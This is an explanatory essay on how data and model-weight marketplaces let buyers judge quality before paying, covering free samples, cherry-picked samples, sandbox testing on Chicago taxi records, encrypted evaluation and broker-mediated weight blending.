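One of those assumptions is that the buyer may use free samples only to judge quality. If the buyer could also use them in its estimate, the result would undermine itself, because competition pushes sellers to give the maximum number of samples in the same market where a buyer could collect the most without paying. The buyer in the example wanted 11 samples. If ten sellers each gave five, it would have 50 measurements of the quantity it wanted to estimate and no reason to buy any.

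Ananthakrishnan and colleagues defend the assumption by citing evaluation-only licences and sandboxes. But to enforce a licence, the seller must prove what the buyer did with the information, which is the problem Propel ran into.

Drakopoulos and Makhdoumi (2023), in *Providing Data Samples for Free*, study a buyer who keeps the samples. The usual advice to a seller is to sell everything at once, because each record she releases lowers the value of the rest. Suppose the buyer's own estimate has an error variance of 1, and the seller has nine records that each have an error variance of 1. All nine together would reduce the buyer's error variance to 0.1, an improvement of 0.9. If she gives one away, the error variance falls to 0.5, and the other eight can reduce it by only 0.4, less than half of the original improvement.

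Drakopoulos and Makhdoumi found that this reasoning holds when the buyer only wants a more precise estimate. It can fail when the buyer wants to make a better decision and starts from a mistaken estimate. A shop that is wrongly sure its customers will not accept higher prices expects to learn nothing new from pricing data, so it will pay little for them. A free sample that casts doubt on its belief can raise what it will pay for the rest. Under some conditions, a seller who starts with free samples earns more than one who sells all the data in a single round.

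Rivera Mora and Rodriguez (2025) give a similar example in *Information Selling under Prior Disagreement*. A manager must decide whether to update a firewall. He is 90% sure he knows whether his firm's data are vulnerable or safe. The right decision is worth 1 to him and the wrong one 0. He expects to be right 90% of the time without help, so he will pay at most 0.1 to learn the truth. The seller thinks the data are equally likely to be vulnerable or safe.

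She first runs a free test. If the manager is wrong, the test always raises doubt. If he is right, it raises doubt one time in nine and otherwise proves him right. If the test raises doubt, his confidence that he is right falls to 50%, and he will then pay 0.5 for the full answer. The seller thinks there is a 5/9 chance of this, so she expects to earn 5/18, or about 0.28, nearly three times what she could charge at the start. The manager thinks the chance is only 20%, so he expects to pay 0.1 on average.

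Rivera Mora and Rodriguez found that selling in stages earns more than selling everything at once only when buyer and seller start with different beliefs. They also found that a regulator whose beliefs lie between the buyer's and the seller's could help the buyer by banning free samples, because with samples the buyer ends up paying more than he expected for the same information.

Some samples are big enough to replace the product. Datastream Group, an American data broker, gave a journalist 3.6 billion location points from Germans' phones as a free preview of a monthly subscription, according to The Record's *US company's geolocation data transaction draws intense scrutiny in Germany*. Datarade, an online marketplace for data, had put the two in touch. Journalists identified several people in the data without buying anything. They also found that some device identifiers and timestamps were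 wrong, so the sample did reveal problems with the data's quality. But it was so large that it also gave away much of what a buyer might want, and it exposed people who had no part in the deal.

### Proving quality to a competitor

In *Data Evaluation*, Zheng, Tian and Li consider a seller who competes with the buyer for customers. The data help both firms predict demand and are worth more when demand varies widely. Only the seller knows whether it does.

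Suppose good data are worth 50 to the buyer and poor data 30. A seller with good data cannot just ask for 50, because a seller with poor data would ask for 50 too. She can instead give away a part worth 20 and sell the rest for 30. The seller with poor data has no reason to copy her, since he can already get 30 without giving anything away. The free sample proves that her data are good, but she still receives 30, the same as he does. The two sellers also receive equal payments in Zheng and colleagues' model.

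She could also prove her data's quality by selling only part of it and keeping the rest secret, which gives her an advantage over the buyer in their shared market. Suppose this advantage is worth 8 to a good seller but only 5 to a poor one, since inside knowledge of demand matters less when demand is steady. If she charges 25 for the part she sells, a poor seller who copied her would get 25 + 5 = 30, no more than before, while she gets 25 + 8 = 33. Compared with this partial sale, free samples raise the price from 25 to 30 and give the buyer the whole dataset, but they cut her profit from 33 to 30.

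The abstract of *Data Evaluation* adds that both kinds of seller may prefer that the buyer not learn the quality of their data. If nine in ten sellers have good data, a buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 30 = 48 for a full dataset, which is more than either kind of seller could earn by letting the buyer find out. In adverse selection, this average price drives good sellers away, but here good sellers are common enough to accept it.

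The result depends on the two firms being rivals. If their products complement each other, the seller has no advantage to protect, and a seller with good data does best by leaving the buyer uncertain and charging the average price. In this model, the buyer infers quality from how much data the seller gives away, not from what the records contain. The main results did not change when Zheng and colleagues let the records themselves provide some evidence of quality.

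### Samples the seller has chosen

When buyers judge data by the sample records themselves, it matters who picked those records. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assume that free samples are random draws from the data on sale, and they list relaxing this assumption as future work.

A seller with a high variance has taken ten measurements of a number whose true value is 10:

6.2, 8.0, 8.9, 9.6, 9.9, 10.3, 10.7, 11.3, 12.0, 13.1

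The seller's measurements have a variance of about 4, but she selects five to show the buyer (9.6, 9.9, 10.3, 10.7 and 11.3) whose variance is 0.45. All five are real measurements, yet they raise the buyer's confidence that her data are good from 50% to 89%. An honest seller whose data had a true variance of 1, and whose five random samples also had a variance of 1, would have raised it only to 78%. If both sellers have the same cost, the dishonest one wins the sale. At a cost of 1.5 she sells 8 samples, and the buyer expects a squared error of about 0.17 but gets 0.5.

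Gao studies this kind of seller, who leaves out records until the rest looks like a better dataset. The seller gains because it is easier to check that records are real than that none are missing. In Gao's model the drawback of leaving records out is a smaller sample, so the sellers who gain are those with a lot of poor data. Sellers with a small amount of good data lose, because buyers suspect them even though they show everything they have. The deception works only if the buyer is unsure how much data the seller has, because a buyer who saw five measurements and knew the seller had ten would ask about the other five.

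A buyer who knows how a sample was selected can sometimes learn more from it than from a random one. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, compared the highest values from a larger set with the same number of random ones and found that either can be more informative, depending on how the data are distributed. If the best of a hundred records is poor, the buyer knows that all hundred are. But people may not account for selection well. In a laboratory test of a related model, *Persuasion Bias in Science*, the players who judged the evidence departed significantly from the theory's predictions, and the players who could select it always benefited.

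Besides selecting good records, a seller can mislead buyers by correcting the sample. Suppose a tenth of a seller's transcripts contain errors, and she corrects a hundred transcripts by hand and offers those as the sample. The buyer finds no errors but cannot tell from the sample whether the rest of the collection is clean. An old sample can mislead even when the seller is honest. If 2% of the entries in a business directory become wrong each month and nobody updates it, a random sample taken when the directory was new will contain no errors, but two years later 38% of the entries will be wrong.

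A third party, such as the marketplace, could fix most of these problems by drawing a random sample on the day of the sale from the file the buyer will receive. The seller of the ten measurements would then have one chance in 252 of getting the five she wanted. The seller of the transcripts would have to correct all of them, and the buyer would then get transcripts as good as the sample. The directory's errors would show up in the sample. But the seller must trust the third party with the whole file, and some owners of easily copied data will refuse.

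*Performance Scaling via Optimal Transport* (2023), which uses small pilot samples to predict how a model will perform once trained on the full data, says that every record must have an equal chance of being sampled, for example by shuffling the file and taking the first records. The buyer can also check the sample against the full data after delivery. Suppose a sample of a hundred transcripts had no errors, but a tenth of the delivered transcripts do. A random sample of that size would be error-free only about once in 38,000 draws, so the buyer can be confident that the seller cheated. A regulator could run the same kind of check on a seller's samples over many sales. But these checks may not deter a seller who sells once under a name she does not need again.

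Zhang and Zhu's buyers often paid for rare cases, which even a random sample can miss. If one scan in a thousand shows the rare disease a developer wants to detect, a random sample of 100 scans will contain no example of it about nine times out of ten. To learn how many such scans there are, the developer has to run a test on the full dataset.

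## Testing data in a marketplace's sandbox: Chicago taxi records

In a sandbox, the marketplace keeps the seller's full dataset on computers it controls, runs the buyer's code on the data, and returns a result. If that result is only an accuracy score, the buyer learns how useful the data are to its own model without getting a copy. Because the marketplace tests the same file it will later deliver, the seller cannot pick out flattering records, as it could if it were offering free samples.

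A buyer with a score for every dataset still has to account for overlap between them when deciding which to buy. In *Try Before You Buy*, circulated in 2020 and published in 2022, Santiago Andrés Azcoitia and Nikolaos Laoutaris propose two algorithms for this problem. One uses a single score per dataset, and the other uses new scores obtained after each purchase.

### How the two versions work

In both versions, the marketplace trains the buyer's algorithm on each dataset and reports the resulting accuracy. The buyer has to know how much money a given accuracy is worth to it. Azcoitia and Laoutaris think most companies can estimate this from their own records, such as how sales responded to better recommendations. In their tests, they treat an accuracy of 0.60 as worth 0.60, and the examples below do the same.

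They call the simpler version stand-alone. The buyer starts with the dataset whose score exceeds its price by the most, then works down the list. It buys each dataset if

expected gain − price ≥ −λ × (*v*\* − *v*)

*v* is the value of the accuracy the buyer already has, and *v*\* is the value of the best accuracy it could reach with the data on offer. The marketplace can tell the buyer *v*\*, or the buyer can guess it. The risk parameter λ sets how large an expected loss the buyer will accept on one purchase in the hope that later ones will make up for it. With λ = 0, the buyer must expect at least to break even on every dataset it buys. With λ = 0.1, it will accept an expected loss of up to a tenth of the value it could still gain.

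The gain from the first dataset is its score. For later ones, the buyer has to guess how much of the score would be new, and Azcoitia and Laoutaris suggest this estimate:

expected gain = (last dataset's actual gain ÷ last dataset's score) × next dataset's score × (*a*\* − *a*)

where *a* is the buyer's accuracy so far and *a*\* is the best it could reach. The fraction measures how much the last dataset overlapped with what the buyer already had. If the last dataset scored 0.50 alone but added only 0.05, the buyer assumes that the next one will also add only a tenth of what its score suggests. The final factor lowers the estimate further as the room for improvement shrinks.

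The assisted version replaces this guess with a measurement. After each purchase, the marketplace combines the buyer's datasets with each remaining one in turn, retrains the algorithm and reports the new accuracy. The buyer then applies the same λ rule to the measured gains. With 16 datasets, the stand-alone version takes 16 training runs and the assisted version at most 16 + 15 + … + 1 = 136, compared with 65,535 for testing every combination.

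For common tasks, the marketplace or the sellers could instead compute scores in advance and publish them beside each description. These scores would be less exact because the buyer's algorithm may differ from the one used to compute them, and sellers who computed their own scores could exaggerate.

### A near-duplicate and a better match

Suppose three taxi companies sell their ride records for 0.12 each. Companies A and B work the same streets by day, and company C works at night.

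| Datasets bought | Accuracy | Total price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| A and B | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| A and C | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| A, B and C | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

With λ = 0, a buyer using either version starts with A. A buyer using the stand-alone version then considers B, which has the next-highest score. The buyer has no evidence of overlap yet, so the fraction in the formula is 1 and the expected gain is 0.58 × (0.82 − 0.60) = 0.128, just above the price. The buyer purchases B, but its accuracy rises by only 0.02.

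The buyer now knows that B mostly repeated A, and the formula applies the same discount to C. The expected gain from C is (0.02 ÷ 0.58) × 0.30 × (0.82 − 0.62), or about 0.002, so the buyer stops. The buyer's profit is 0.38, which is 0.10 less than if it had stopped after A.

A buyer using the assisted version gets new scores after buying A. The marketplace reports that accuracy would be 0.62 with B added and 0.80 with C added. The buyer buys C and stops, because adding B as well would raise accuracy by only 0.02. The buyer's profit is 0.56. The assisted version needs three more training runs than the stand-alone version.

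### Data that pay off only in combination

Some datasets are worth little unless the buyer also has a second, related dataset. Suppose one seller has medical scans and another has the diagnoses that go with them. Each dataset costs 0.20 and gives an accuracy of 0.15 on its own, but together they give 0.90, for a profit of 0.50.

With λ = 0, the buyer buys neither the scans nor the diagnoses, because each on its own would lose it 0.05. With λ = 0.1, it will accept a loss of up to 0.09 on the first purchase, so it buys the scans. In the assisted version, the marketplace reports that the diagnoses would add 0.75, and the buyer buys them. In the stand-alone version, the buyer estimates their gain at 0.15 × 0.75, or about 0.11. By that estimate, buying them would lose about 0.09, more than the 0.075 it will now accept, so it stops with the scans and loses 0.05. With λ = 0.12, it would have bought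 both, but a higher λ also makes a buyer more likely to pay for data that turn out to be useless.

Azcoitia and Laoutaris simulated this problem by setting accuracy equal to the share of the data bought, weighted by importance and raised to a power. With a power of 0.5, half the data gives an accuracy of 0.71, and later purchases add less. With a power of 3, half the data gives only 0.125, and most of the gain comes from the last purchases.

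At powers of 0.5 and 1, the assisted version matched the best possible profit, which a buyer who knew the accuracy of every combination would earn. The stand-alone version stayed above 90% of that profit. Buyers who could not test the data and chose by price or size earned less than 50% of it once all the datasets together cost more than perfect accuracy was worth, and some lost money.

At a power of 3, the assisted version no longer matched the best possible profit, though it still did better than the alternatives. The stand-alone version earned less but, unlike in the example of the scans, avoided losses in these simulations.

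### The Chicago test

For a test on real data, Azcoitia and Laoutaris used 11.1 million taxi rides from the first eight months of 2019, which Chicago publishes because taxi companies must report them to the city. They treated the 15 largest companies as sellers and combined the rest into a sixteenth. The buyer wanted to forecast hourly taxi demand in one district, Jefferson Park. The buyer trained a standard statistical forecasting model on six weeks of rides and compared its forecasts with actual demand over the following two weeks. With the best data, the forecasts had an accuracy of about 0.90.

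When prices were unrelated to value, both versions earned over 90% of the best possible profit. When each company's price depended on its number of drivers, profits fell faster as prices rose, because the more useful datasets tended to cost more. Both versions still beat buying without a test.

A taxi company's size was an unreliable guide to the value of its data in this market. The number of taxi licences a company held explained only about 54% of the variation in how much its data improved the forecast, because the big companies did most of their business elsewhere in the city. A buyer who paid by volume would have overpaid some of the big companies.

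These results come from one district and one fortnight, and the researchers chose the district because a good forecast there needed several companies' data. They used the same fortnight to score the datasets and to measure the buyer's profit, so the test does not show whether the chosen datasets would have kept giving good forecasts in May.

The sellers also set their prices before the tests. If company C in the example had seen its new score after the buyer bought A, it could have raised its price from 0.12 to just under 0.20, and the buyer would still have gained from the purchase. The marketplace therefore has to hide the scores from sellers, or at least stop them from changing their prices after the tests.

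### Testing encrypted data

In an ordinary sandbox, the marketplace's operator can see the seller's data and the buyer's model. In a 2021 paper also called *Try Before You Buy*, Song, Cao and colleagues designed a system called Primal to hide both from the operator.

A neural network starts by multiplying each number in a record by a weight and adding up the results. Primal uses a form of encryption in which a key lets its holder calculate a particular weighted sum of encrypted numbers without decrypting the individual numbers. The sellers encrypt their records and upload them to the cloud company that runs the marketplace. The buyer multiplies its model's weights by secret random numbers, turns the weights of the first layer into keys and gives the cloud company the result.

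Suppose a record consists of the numbers 4 and 1, and the buyer's weights are 2 and 3, so the true weighted sum is 11. The buyer multiplies both weights by a secret 5, and the cloud company calculates 10 × 4 + 15 × 1 = 55. Primal's networks then square each sum, which gives 3,025. If that is the network's output, the buyer divides it by 25 and gets 121, the square of the true sum. If the network has more layers, the buyer adjusts the later layers' weights so that the earlier secret numbers cancel out.

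The buyer uses these decrypted predictions to find records on which the model's two most likely answers are almost tied, because the model can learn the most from them. It buys these records in small batches, so that once the model has learned from one, it is no longer uncertain about near-copies. This avoids the mistake of the buyer who bought both A and B. Before the buyer pays, the cloud company retrains the encrypted model on the chosen records, and the buyer checks the new predictions for signs that the records are irrelevant or mislabeled.

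Song and colleagues tested Primal on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, which they divided among 100 simulated sellers. Choosing records this way led to about 60% fewer prediction errors than choosing them at random. The check for wrong labels was more than 80% accurate and worked better on batches of 10 images than on batches of 50.

Primal turned out to be insecure. Qian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Evaluation via Functional Encryption, Revisited*, point out that the cloud company must know the disguised weights to calculate the sums. In the example, it knows that 10 times the first number plus 15 times the second makes 55. If it also learns from another part of the same layer that 7 times the first minus 7 times the second makes 21, it can solve the two equations and recover the 4 and the 1.

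Primal also lets the buyer hold the master key, which can make a key for any set of weights. A buyer with access to the encrypted records could read the data one number at a time by giving each number in turn a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. The buyer could also agree with the cloud company to train a second model on the encrypted records without paying. Song and colleagues assumed that the cloud company would follow the rules and did not consider conflicts between buyers and sellers.

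Qian and colleagues propose a fix that hides the weights, ties each key to particular data and gives the master key to a trusted third party. The seller no longer has to trust the buyer, but must trust the third party not to collude with the cloud company.

Researchers are still working on the problem. *PrivaDE* (Wong, Ciampi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol for scoring datasets in blockchain-based marketplaces without fully exposing the data or the buyer's model. *Sell Data to AI Algorithms Without Revealing It* (2025) describes how buyers can score data that stay encrypted throughout, and reports that the method can scale to large language models.

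### What buyers can try now

*A Survey of Data Marketplaces and Their Business Models*, by Azcoitia and Laoutaris, studied 97 companies that trade data and found that 67% described some way for buyers to see or test data before buying it. These included free samples, trial periods, live demonstrations, buyers' ratings and sandboxes. The two companies it named as having sandboxes were Battlefin, which deals in data for investors, and Otonomo, which deals in data from cars.

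Samples and timed access are still common. Snowflake, which stores and processes companies' data in the cloud, requires every paid listing on its public marketplace to include a trial, according to its guide *Prepare data for a listing*. The seller decides whether to limit the trial by time, by content or both. For example, it can show every row to customers who have paid and only the last seven days to everyone else. A buyer who ran the Chicago test on such a trial would score only a week of rides and might learn little about the value of six weeks.

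Snowflake advises sellers to make a sample resemble the full data, with the same columns and a similar spread of values. It also suggests offering old or made-up records, and gives the example of a dog-training company that shows buyers invented prices for a fictional breed, the Acadian Hound. Buyers can learn from invented records how the seller has organised its data, but testing a model on those records would reveal little about the real data's value.

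A Snowflake trial lets the buyer query the data much as if it had bought them and see the rows on its screen, so it is not a sandbox. A timed trial of the full dataset therefore protects the seller mainly when the data go out of date quickly. Even then, according to Snowflake's *Explore listings*, other accounts in the same organisation can start new trials when one account's trial expires. A company with twelve accounts could extend a 30-day trial of a daily feed to almost a year.

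Trials are optional on AWS Data Exchange, the data marketplace of Amazon's cloud business. Sellers can add a sample and a data dictionary, which describes the tables and columns, and buyers can download both before subscribing. On one product page, AWS warns that sample data "may not accurately represent the actual content of the product".

Another Amazon service, AWS Clean Rooms ML, comes closer to the sandbox that Azcoitia and Laoutaris had in mind. One company supplies a model, others supply data, and the service trains the model without showing the companies each other's data. The companies must decide who will receive the results when they set up the arrangement, and they cannot change this later. The service is designed for companies that have already agreed to work together, so a buyer comparing 16 sellers would first have to reach an agreement with each of them.

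### What a buyer can take out of a sandbox

A buyer's code could carry data out of the sandbox. It could save the records in a file disguised as a trained model, or crash on purpose and put a customer's details in the error message. To guard against such leaks, AWS lets companies cap the size of the trained model's files, as its *TrainedModelsConfigurationPolicy* describes. Since September 2025, companies have also been able to remove personal details and numbers from the error summaries that other members receive, according to AWS (2025).

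Ocean Protocol, which makes software for data marketplaces, lets no algorithm run on a new dataset until the seller gives permission, because a rogue algorithm could extract the whole dataset. The seller can limit that permission to particular algorithms.

Approving a buyer's code takes expertise, since code can leak data even when the buyer means no harm. A post published by Secret Network gives the example of a decision tree, a model that sorts records into smaller and smaller groups. If the tree keeps dividing until each group holds a single record, it has more or less stored the dataset. A seller can easily see that code for calculating an average is safe, but may need to hire an expert to judge a neural network.

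Returning only a score closes most of these routes if the marketplace calculates it. If the buyer's code calculates the score, it could report an "accuracy" of 0.4127 when 4127 is part of a customer's card number. Even when the marketplace does the calculation, the buyer could write code that makes more or fewer mistakes depending on what is in the data.

This leak is small for a large dataset. A score on 1,000 test examples has 1,001 possible values, so it can reveal at most about 10 bits. A buyer who ran 1,000 rigged tests could extract at most about 1,250 bytes, much less than a single medical scan. But a forecast of high or low demand is a single bit, so one rigged test could reveal it.

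A buyer can also benefit from repeated tests without trying to copy anything. It could run hundreds of versions of its model on the seller's data, find the best design and then train that design on data it already owns. To prevent abuse, Azcoitia and Laoutaris suggest that the marketplace cap the number of tests for each task and raise the cap as the buyer makes purchases. Such a cap need not hinder an honest buyer. With 16 sellers, the assisted version needs 16 tests at the start and 15 more only after the first purchase. The marketplace would have to count tests by company, since a buyer could otherwise avoid the cap by opening more accounts.

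The marketplace can also add random noise to the scores, and AWS lets companies choose a noise level for the performance figures it reports. Noise of a point or two would not have hidden C's advantage over B in the taxi example, but it would make small gains hard to see.

### Choosing data by a lucky score

The dataset with the highest score may have scored highest by luck. Suppose 16 datasets are equally good, and a model trained on any of them would be right 70% of the time. If the marketplace tests each model on 100 validation examples, a typical score will be off by about 4.6 percentage points. If those errors are independent, the highest of the 16 scores will average about 78%, and the buyer may pay for a dataset expecting eight points more accuracy than it will give. With 10,000 validation examples, the highest score would average about 71%.

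The problem gets worse when the buyer chooses individual records, because there are far more combinations to choose from. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *DAVED*, prove a limit for buyers who do this with a simple linear model and a large pool of records. In the worst case, their error exceeds that of the best possible choice by at least an amount proportional to

σ²*d*/*n*

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, *d* is the number of inputs to the model and *n* is the number of validation examples. With 30 inputs and a noise variance of 1, this is 0.3 for 100 validation examples and 0.01 for 3,000. The buyer could do as well by throwing away the seller's data and training on the validation examples alone.

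Lu and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing records, averaging the results over 100 simulated buyers. One task was to estimate children's bone age in months from X-rays of their hands, using up to 100 purchased images. Choosing images at random gave a mean squared error of 1,309. Four methods that relied on 100 validation examples all did worse, with errors between 1,387 and 3,529. The same four methods beat random choice at predicting ratings from drug reviews.

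Their own method, DAVED, had an error of 785 on the X-rays. It needs the cases the buyer wants to make predictions about, but not the right answers for them. Suppose the buyer wants to predict the rent of a flat of 50 square metres, and rents are proportional to floor area apart from some noise. If the buyer purchases records of other flats, the expected squared error from the noise is

σ² × 50² ÷ (sum of the squared floor areas in the purchased records)

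Two records of 50-square-metre flats reduce this to σ²/2, and a single record of a 150-square-metre flat reduces it to σ²/9. The buyer can therefore choose the larger flat's record without seeing any rents. DAVED does the same calculation with many inputs at once and also accounts for each record's price.

But a method that ignores labels, such as DAVED, cannot detect wrong ones. If the seller had filled in the rents at random, the larger flat would look just as attractive. A buyer could choose records with DAVED and then ask the marketplace for a single validation score before paying, much as Song and colleagues' buyer checks its chosen records. On 100 examples that score could still easily be off by four or five points, but the buyer would no longer be choosing the highest of many noisy scores.

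## A broker that tests model weights for the buyer

A marketplace can test a dataset for a buyer and return only a score. Sales of model weights need a similar service, because a buyer who receives the weights for testing can keep them without paying, and a seller who receives the buyer's test examples can cheat. *Gimme That Model!* (2020) points out that the seller could work out the answers by hand and pass them off as the model's.

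In *Train 'n Trade* (Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala, 2023), a broker tests the weights for the buyer. The buyers and sellers are companies that each train their own model and could save money by buying each other's trained weights. The buyer blends the seller's weights into its own model, so it needs to know how well the blended model would perform.

### Why the broker has to line up the networks

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units, each of which passes on a weighted sum of the numbers it receives. The order of the units within a layer doesn't affect the answer, so two networks can do the same job with their units in different orders.

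Suppose companies A and B each have a tiny network that subtracts one number, *y*, from another, *x*. In A's network, unit 1 copies *x*, unit 2 copies *y*, and the output is unit 1 minus unit 2. In B's, unit 1 copies *y*, unit 2 copies *x*, and the output is unit 2 minus unit 1. Both are correct, but if the broker averages their weights, both units calculate (*x* + *y*)/2. Each output weight becomes 0, the average of 1 and −1, so the averaged network always outputs 0. If the broker first swaps B's two units, the networks match and the averaged network subtracts correctly.

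Real networks have far more possible orders. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, calculate that for a network with three layers of 512 units, the number of equivalent orders has almost 3,500 digits. Their weight-matching method looks for the order that brings one network's weights as close as possible to the other's. Finding the best order exactly is too hard, so the method improves the order one layer at a time, which takes seconds or minutes.

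### One round of trading

A round in Huang and colleagues' market works like this:

1. Each company trains its model a little further and sends the weights to the broker.
2. The broker lines up the seller's units with the buyer's and blends the weights: blend = (1 − α) × buyer's weights + α × seller's weights. It chooses the α between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest loss, a measure of a model's errors, on its own validation data.
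3. The broker privately tells each company its gain-from-trade, the improvement it would get by buying: gain-from-trade = loss of its own weights − loss of the blend.
4. If the gain is positive, the company can ask to buy. Buyer and seller then each report to the broker what the seller's weights are worth.
5. If the buyer's figure is at least as high as the seller's, the broker sets the price halfway between them, collects the payment and sends the buyer the blend. Otherwise there is no sale.

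If the buyer's model has a loss of 1.2 and the best blend has a loss of 0.9, the gain-from-trade is 0.3. The buyer learns the gain without receiving any of the seller's weights. If both companies buy, one of them pays only the difference between the two prices.

A buyer who pays for a blend can recover the seller's whole model, however small the seller's share, α, is. Suppose α is 0.25, one of the buyer's weights is 2, and the blended weight is 2.5. The seller's weight must be (2.5 − 0.75 × 2) ÷ 0.25 = 4. The buyer can repeat this for every weight and resell the result, so the seller should charge for the full model.

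### Why the buyer understates its value

The broker can measure the gain but not what it is worth in money. *An Auction-based Marketplace for Model Trading in Federated Learning* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 1% improvement that brings one company a million dollars and another a thousand. The broker therefore has to ask the buyer, who has a reason to name a low figure.

The seller does not know the buyer's value either. Huang and colleagues have the seller report the price that would earn the most, on average, from a buyer who could only take it or leave it. If *F*(*P*) is the probability that the buyer's value is *P* or less, a seller who asks *P* earns *P* × (1 − *F*(*P*)) on average. This is highest at

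*P*\* = (1 − *F*(*P*\*)) / *F*′(*P*\*)

where *F*′ is the probability density. If the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, *F*(*P*) is *P* and *F*′(*P*) is 1. The rule becomes *P*\* = 1 − *P*\*, so the seller asks 0.5.

A buyer whose value is 0.8 and who reports it honestly pays 0.65, the midpoint between that report and the seller's ask of 0.5. But the buyer can work out that the seller will ask 0.5, and it saves 0.15 by reporting 0.5 as well. The rule is therefore not incentive compatible, meaning that the parties do not always do best by telling the truth.

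The seller's formula doesn't fit the midpoint rule either, unless buyers understate their values. Against honest buyers, a seller earns 0.31 on average by asking 0.5 and 0.33 by asking a third, because the lower price sells more often and the buyer's report still raises the final price above the asking price. Asking 0.5 is best only if buyers always lower their bids to the asking price.

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed this way of setting a price, in which a buyer and a seller make sealed offers and each knows only its own value. In the standard example, both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, the buyer bids two-thirds of its value plus 1/12, and the seller asks two-thirds of its value plus 1/4. Suppose the weights are worth 0.6 to the buyer, and selling them to a competitor would cost the seller 0.4. The buyer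 bids 0.48 and the seller asks 0.52, so there is no sale, although both would gain at a price of 0.5. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) found that people who played 50 rounds of this game made offers close to the predicted ones.

### What the seller can work out

A seller who knew the buyer's gain could ask for its full value, and the buyer would have to report at least that much to get the weights. Huang and colleagues prove that the seller can work out limits on the buyer's gain from the two proportions and the seller's own gain, all of which the broker reveals. The result covers only linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Gain here is the error before the trade divided by the error after it, so a gain above 1 is an improvement.

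Let A be the seller and B the buyer. α is the share of B's weights in A's best blend, β is the share of A's weights in B's, and Δ is A's gain. B's gain is then at least

((1 − √Δ × (1 − α)) / ((1 − β) + √Δ × (1 − α − β + 2αβ)))²

The upper limit is the same formula with the signs in front of √Δ reversed. If α and β are both 0.5 and Δ is 1.5, the lower limit is 0.12, which adds no information because B would not have asked to buy unless its gain was above 1. The upper limit is invalid because its denominator is negative.

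In their pricing experiment, Huang and colleagues used the lower limit as the seller's asking price. In this example, if the buyer's gain is also 1.5 and the buyer reports it honestly, the price is the midpoint of 0.12 and 1.5, or 0.81. They acknowledge that such prices differ from those that truthful reports would give.

The seller can often do better with simpler arithmetic. If the broker uses the same validation data for both companies and chooses the proportions to minimise the error it reports, a linear model's squared error follows a parabola along the line between the two sets of weights. Both companies' best blends are at the bottom of it. A's distance from the bottom is proportional to α and B's to β, and the error rises with the square of the distance. So

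B's gain − 1 = (A's gain − 1) × (β/α)²

With the same numbers, B's gain is exactly 1.5. If α were 0.25, β 0.75 and A's gain 1.1, B's would be 1.9. In this setting, each company can therefore calculate the other's gain, even though the broker reports the gains "privately". The seller still has to guess how much money the improvement is worth to the buyer.

Cui and colleagues tried to make buyers name that figure honestly. In their auction, a buyer bids an amount per unit of improvement and pays nothing if its model does not improve. They prove that if a seller offers a copy to everyone, buyers will bid below their true value because nobody has to outbid anyone. Suppose four buyers value a model at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the seller offers two copies at a price equal to the highest losing bid. The top two pay 0.6 each, and neither could pay less by bidding lower. But the other two get no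 copy, even though making one would cost nothing.

In Cui and colleagues' scheme, buyers receive the blend first, evaluate it themselves and report back. A buyer who falsely reported no improvement could keep the blend without paying, which is Arrow's problem again. Cui and colleagues assume that nobody submits manipulated weights or colludes.

### What happened when companies traded weights

Huang and colleagues ran most of their tests without payments, to see whether blending helped. They trained pairs of small networks, one for each company, to classify images. One company had all the examples for half the classes and a tenth of those for the other half, and its partner had the reverse. The companies began trading after five of the 60 passes through their data. The table shows the percentage of test images each classified correctly, with company A's figure first.

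| | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | TinyImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 68.5 / 73.0 | 71.1 / 70.6 | 21.7 / 15.9 |
| Plain averaging, no broker | 82.0 / 82.0 | 70.4 / 67.9 | 20.0 / 19.3 |
| Broker's blend, not lined up | 84.6 / 84.6 | 78.3 / 78.3 | 31.3 / 31.3 |
| Broker's blend, lined up | 87.0 / 87.0 | 79.9 / 79.9 | 31.7 / 31.8 |

On TinyImageNet, trading raised accuracy by 10.02 percentage points for A and 15.93 for B. Averaging the two companies' weights equally left A with a worse model than training alone. Aligning the networks added only about half a point, probably because the companies had been blending weights since early in training, so their networks stayed similar.

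The two companies finish with almost identical scores because the broker picks the best blend of the same two models for both, using the same data. A company that trades models with a competitor therefore gives up any lead it had.

Trading only some layers worked less well than trading all of them. In a test with five-layer networks on MNIST, the companies scored 71.3% and 72.5% alone and 87.0% after trading every layer. They scored 78.9% and 79.8% after trading only the two layers nearest the input, but 66.3% and 72.0% after trading only the last two, which was worse than not trading. Later layers depend on the features that earlier layers produce, so another network's later layers may not fit. The broker's test is supposed to prevent harmful purchases, but a lower loss in each round evidently did not guarantee higher accuracy at the end.

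### Blending larger and more different models

These networks were small even by 2023 standards, and the weight-matching method that Huang and colleagues used does not scale well. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, tested it on pairs of language models that other groups had trained separately. They measured the loss barrier, which is how far the loss of the worst blend exceeds the average loss of the two originals. For models with a billion weights, the barrier was 4.60 with no alignment and 4.75 with weight matching. Their own method, which also rotates and rescales each model's internal representations, reduced the barrier to 0.23.

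Even so, their merged model answered only 64.4% of SciQ science questions correctly, compared with 83.9% for the original. But on text from the collection they used to learn the alignment, a blend containing a tenth of one model predicted words better than either original. A broker who tested on that text would report a gain, which could badly mislead a buyer who wanted a model to answer science questions. The method also needs models with matching architectures and vocabularies.

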